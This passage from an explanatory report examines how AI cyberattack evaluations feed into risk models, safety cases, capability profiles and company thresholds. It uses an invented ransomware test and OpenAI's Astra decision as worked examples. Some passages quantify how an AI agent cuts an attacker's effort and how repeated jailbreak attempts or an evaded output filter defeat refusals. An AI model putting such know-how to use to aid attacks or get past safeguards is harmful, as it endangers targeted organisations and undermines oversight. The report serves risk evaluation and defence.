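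The small-company scenario is the only one with both human and simulated estimates. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of passing each stage were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Despite this agreement on the stages, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.

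The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity such as the number of attackers has no such limit. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average didn't always give wider ranges. One expert gave the same estimates for every task on a benchmark, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI.

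A few high estimates can dominate an average. If eight experts think AI would double the loss and a ninth thinks it would multiply it by 100, the average is a 13-fold increase, which none of them believes. In the real study, the average of the human distribution was above the middle half of the results.

The step from a benchmark task to a change in a risk factor relies most on judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, so running the benchmark more often would make the score more precise but not the conversion. Some conversions are also questionable because neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on.

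The size of the loss is uncertain even without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. SaferAI's models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

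In the invented ransomware test, experts would have to estimate the chance of success at the two untested stages. Suppose they put the chance of getting in between 5% and 50%, and the chance of locking the files between 10% and 80%. With a 40% chance of getting through the tested stages in between, the whole attack succeeds between 0.2% and 16% of the time. If there are 2,000 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is between $4 million and $320 million, an eightyfold range that comes entirely from the two untested stages.

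A risk model also has to define what counts as an attempt, because that determines the correct success rate for the supplied stage. Suppose attackers get in 20% of the time. If the 2,000 attempts include everyone who tries to get in, setting this stage to 100% makes the estimated loss five times too high. If they include only attackers who already have a login, 100% is correct, and multiplying by 20% would make the estimate five times too low.

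### Looking for the stages that cost most

Google DeepMind's approach is to estimate how much effort AI would save an attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical attack chains. It proposes estimating how much time, labour and expertise each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. Testers then concentrate on the bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest. Murray and colleagues count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

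The tests measure how far AI reduces these costs, for example by finishing a stage sooner or succeeding more often. A weighted average of these reductions gives the model's "cost differential score". The weights can reflect how common or serious each attack is.

This helps testers decide what to test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations had paid too little attention to avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. But estimating from a test result how much a model would save an attacker also takes judgement. Their early trial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of 50 challenges, which doesn't show how many hours it would have saved a criminal.

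Suppose a ransomware attack takes a skilled crew 100 hours: 55 to get in, 20 to gain administrator rights, 20 to reach the servers and 5 to lock the files. If the agent handles the two middle stages, which were the ones tested, at almost no cost, the crew needs only 60 hours and can attack two thirds more companies in the same time. If the crew can also buy a login for the price of one hour's work, each attack takes the equivalent of 6 hours and the crew can attack almost 17 times as many companies as it could originally. A tester who ignored the market for logins would greatly underestimate the saving.

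The method could also miss the last stage, which takes 5 hours and so falls below the 10% cutoff, even though defenders might stop most attacks there. The time a stage takes is a good guide to how many attacks people can attempt, but a short stage can still have a low chance of success.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. One kind supports a rule-out claim by arguing that the model lacks a skill the harm requires. The evidence is that, even with good tools and many attempts, the model failed a proxy task, a safer stand-in that should be no harder than that skill.

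This avoids having to estimate the number of attackers or the size of the loss, but every part of the argument must be very secure. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the skill is necessary, 95% sure that the proxy task is no harder than the real one and 95% sure that the tests elicited the model's best performance. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 86%. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that assuming independence is often itself a problem. They suggest using risk models inside safety cases, for example to support a claim that the developer has identified all the main routes to harm.

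The ransomware test can't support an inability argument, because the agent often passed the tested stages and the test provides no evidence about its ability at the others. A developer could next test the last stage, locking the files. If the agent failed all 50 of 50 independent attempts, its success rate would probably be below 6%, which would be decent evidence that it can't complete the attack alone. But a criminal could still complete the attack with the agent's help, by running ordinary ransomware on the servers the agent had reached.

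### Keeping the stages separate

Some researchers think the stages shouldn't be combined at all. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a profile with separate entries for its knowledge of a dangerous subject, how well its safeguards withstand repeated pressure, and how usable its harmful answers are. The last entry also records how often the model gives no such answer. The entries can't sensibly be added because they use different units: a statistical scale of ability, points out of 100, and a percentage.

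Their results for 12 models in chemistry and biology show that a single expected-harm score can hide differences in how often models answer harmful queries and how severe their answers are. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every harmful query, and its answers averaged 69.6 out of 100 for severity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld an answer 10.5% of the time, but the answers it gave averaged 77.1. Multiplying severity by the share of queries answered gives almost the same expected harm for both, 69.6 and 69.0.

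A profile still depends on what the tester counts as part of the model. Claude Opus 4.8 visibly refused only 1% of the harmful queries and returned empty replies to another 17%, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the text. Counting the empty replies as safe gives an expected harm of 63.9, while assuming the model would have answered those queries gives 77.2. The lower figure applies to a customer using the service with the filter on, and the higher one to someone who has got around it.

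The profiles are also better for ranking models than for measuring absolute danger. The automated judge scored harmful answers an average of 18.4 points higher than human experts did. It also rated the models' defences 23.8 points stronger than the experts did.

A profile of the ransomware test would read "supplied, 80%, 50%, not tested". This is accurate but gives a government or developer little help in deciding what to do. It is also too cautious here, because the two tested stages came from the same continuous runs, so the tester can safely combine them into 40%. A profile is most likely to mislead if it omits an untested stage. FUSE, for example, doesn't cover physical work or long projects by autonomous agents, so its biology results include nothing about success in a laboratory.

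### Thresholds for parts and wholes

Developers usually decide on safeguards by comparing a model with a threshold, without estimating an annual loss. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared the cyber thresholds in the frameworks of three companies.

| Framework | Cyber threshold, in short | Part or whole |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Whole, stated as harm |
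| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Either |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of whole attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Either |

In an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic named cyberattacks as a serious risk but put off setting a threshold. It dropped the category in the February version, although it still tests for cyber capabilities. In biology, its CB-2 threshold concerns one part of the chain, the supply of scarce experts.

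To check whether a model meets Google DeepMind's threshold, the company has to test the model's capabilities and also judge how many attackers would use it and what damage they would do, as in a risk model. OpenAI's thresholds are easier to test against, but a model can cross one without anyone having estimated the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

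OpenAI's thresholds list criteria joined by "or", so a model can meet one by succeeding at only one part of an attack. This is sensible for a threshold that triggers precautions, since an attacker who gets a zero-day exploit may be able to do the rest. But a "Critical" rating doesn't necessarily mean that the model has carried out a whole attack.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such decision. The company had been unable to rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

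Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a particular file, and it combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

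Both attacks begin partway through a chain. The first works only if someone gets the victim to open the file, and the second only if the attacker already has an account on the machine. The results are strong evidence for the part of the threshold about exploits, but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems Astra could attack, so extending the finding to "many" systems takes some judgement. OpenAI suitably qualifies its summary, stating that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

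OpenAI's announcement includes no result for an attack on a whole organisation. Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but the range had no defenders, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. The public evidence is therefore weaker for the other half of the threshold, which concerns whole attacks.

Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. According to the system card, OpenAI also encrypted the model's files, monitored its use inside the company and required an alignment test before wider internal use.

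OpenAI then concluded that these safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. Part of its evidence came from a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a risk model, getting past a refusal would be another stage, and an attacker can retry it. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five tries would succeed 36% of the time. OpenAI's other filters and its monitoring of risky accounts should lower that figure. SaferAI leaves this stage out of its models because it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access.

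### What testers should report

The approaches above need different additional evidence, but all depend on knowing what the tester did. Testers could make this clear by reporting the seven items below, shown with possible entries for the ransomware test.

| Item | What to state | Ransomware test |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | Where the agent begins, how the tester prepared that position, and which defences and safeguards are on | Logged in to an ordinary office computer that the tester set up; no defenders; model safeguards off |
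| Items supplied | All access, credentials, information and tools, and what they would cost an attacker | One employee's login, which an attacker might buy, and free hacking tools; no network map |
| Goal text | The exact instruction | "Gain control of the file servers and backups." |
| Stages skipped | Every stage that the tester supplied or left out | Getting in supplied; locking the files not tested |
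| Retries | The number of runs, the limits on each, and whether one success in several tries counts as a pass | 50 runs of up to eight hours; every run counted separately |
| Saved progress | Anything that survives a failure or passes from one run to another | Progress kept within a run; network and agent memory reset between runs |
| Conditional claim | The result in one sentence, with the conditions that limit it | See below |

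Some of this information, such as the details of a realistic network, could help an attacker. A tester can give those details to an independent reviewer and publish only a general description. The number of runs and the list of supplied items will rarely be sensitive.

The conditional claim for the ransomware test would be: "The agent started with an employee's login and was told to take control of the file servers and backups of one simulated company, with no defenders and with the model's safeguards off. It succeeded in 20 of 50 separate runs of up to eight hours." The 95% interval for that success rate is about 28% to 54%, and it applies only to this simulated company. Anyone who extends the claim to a complete ransomware attack should separately list the assumed chances of getting in and of locking the files, and label them as judgements.
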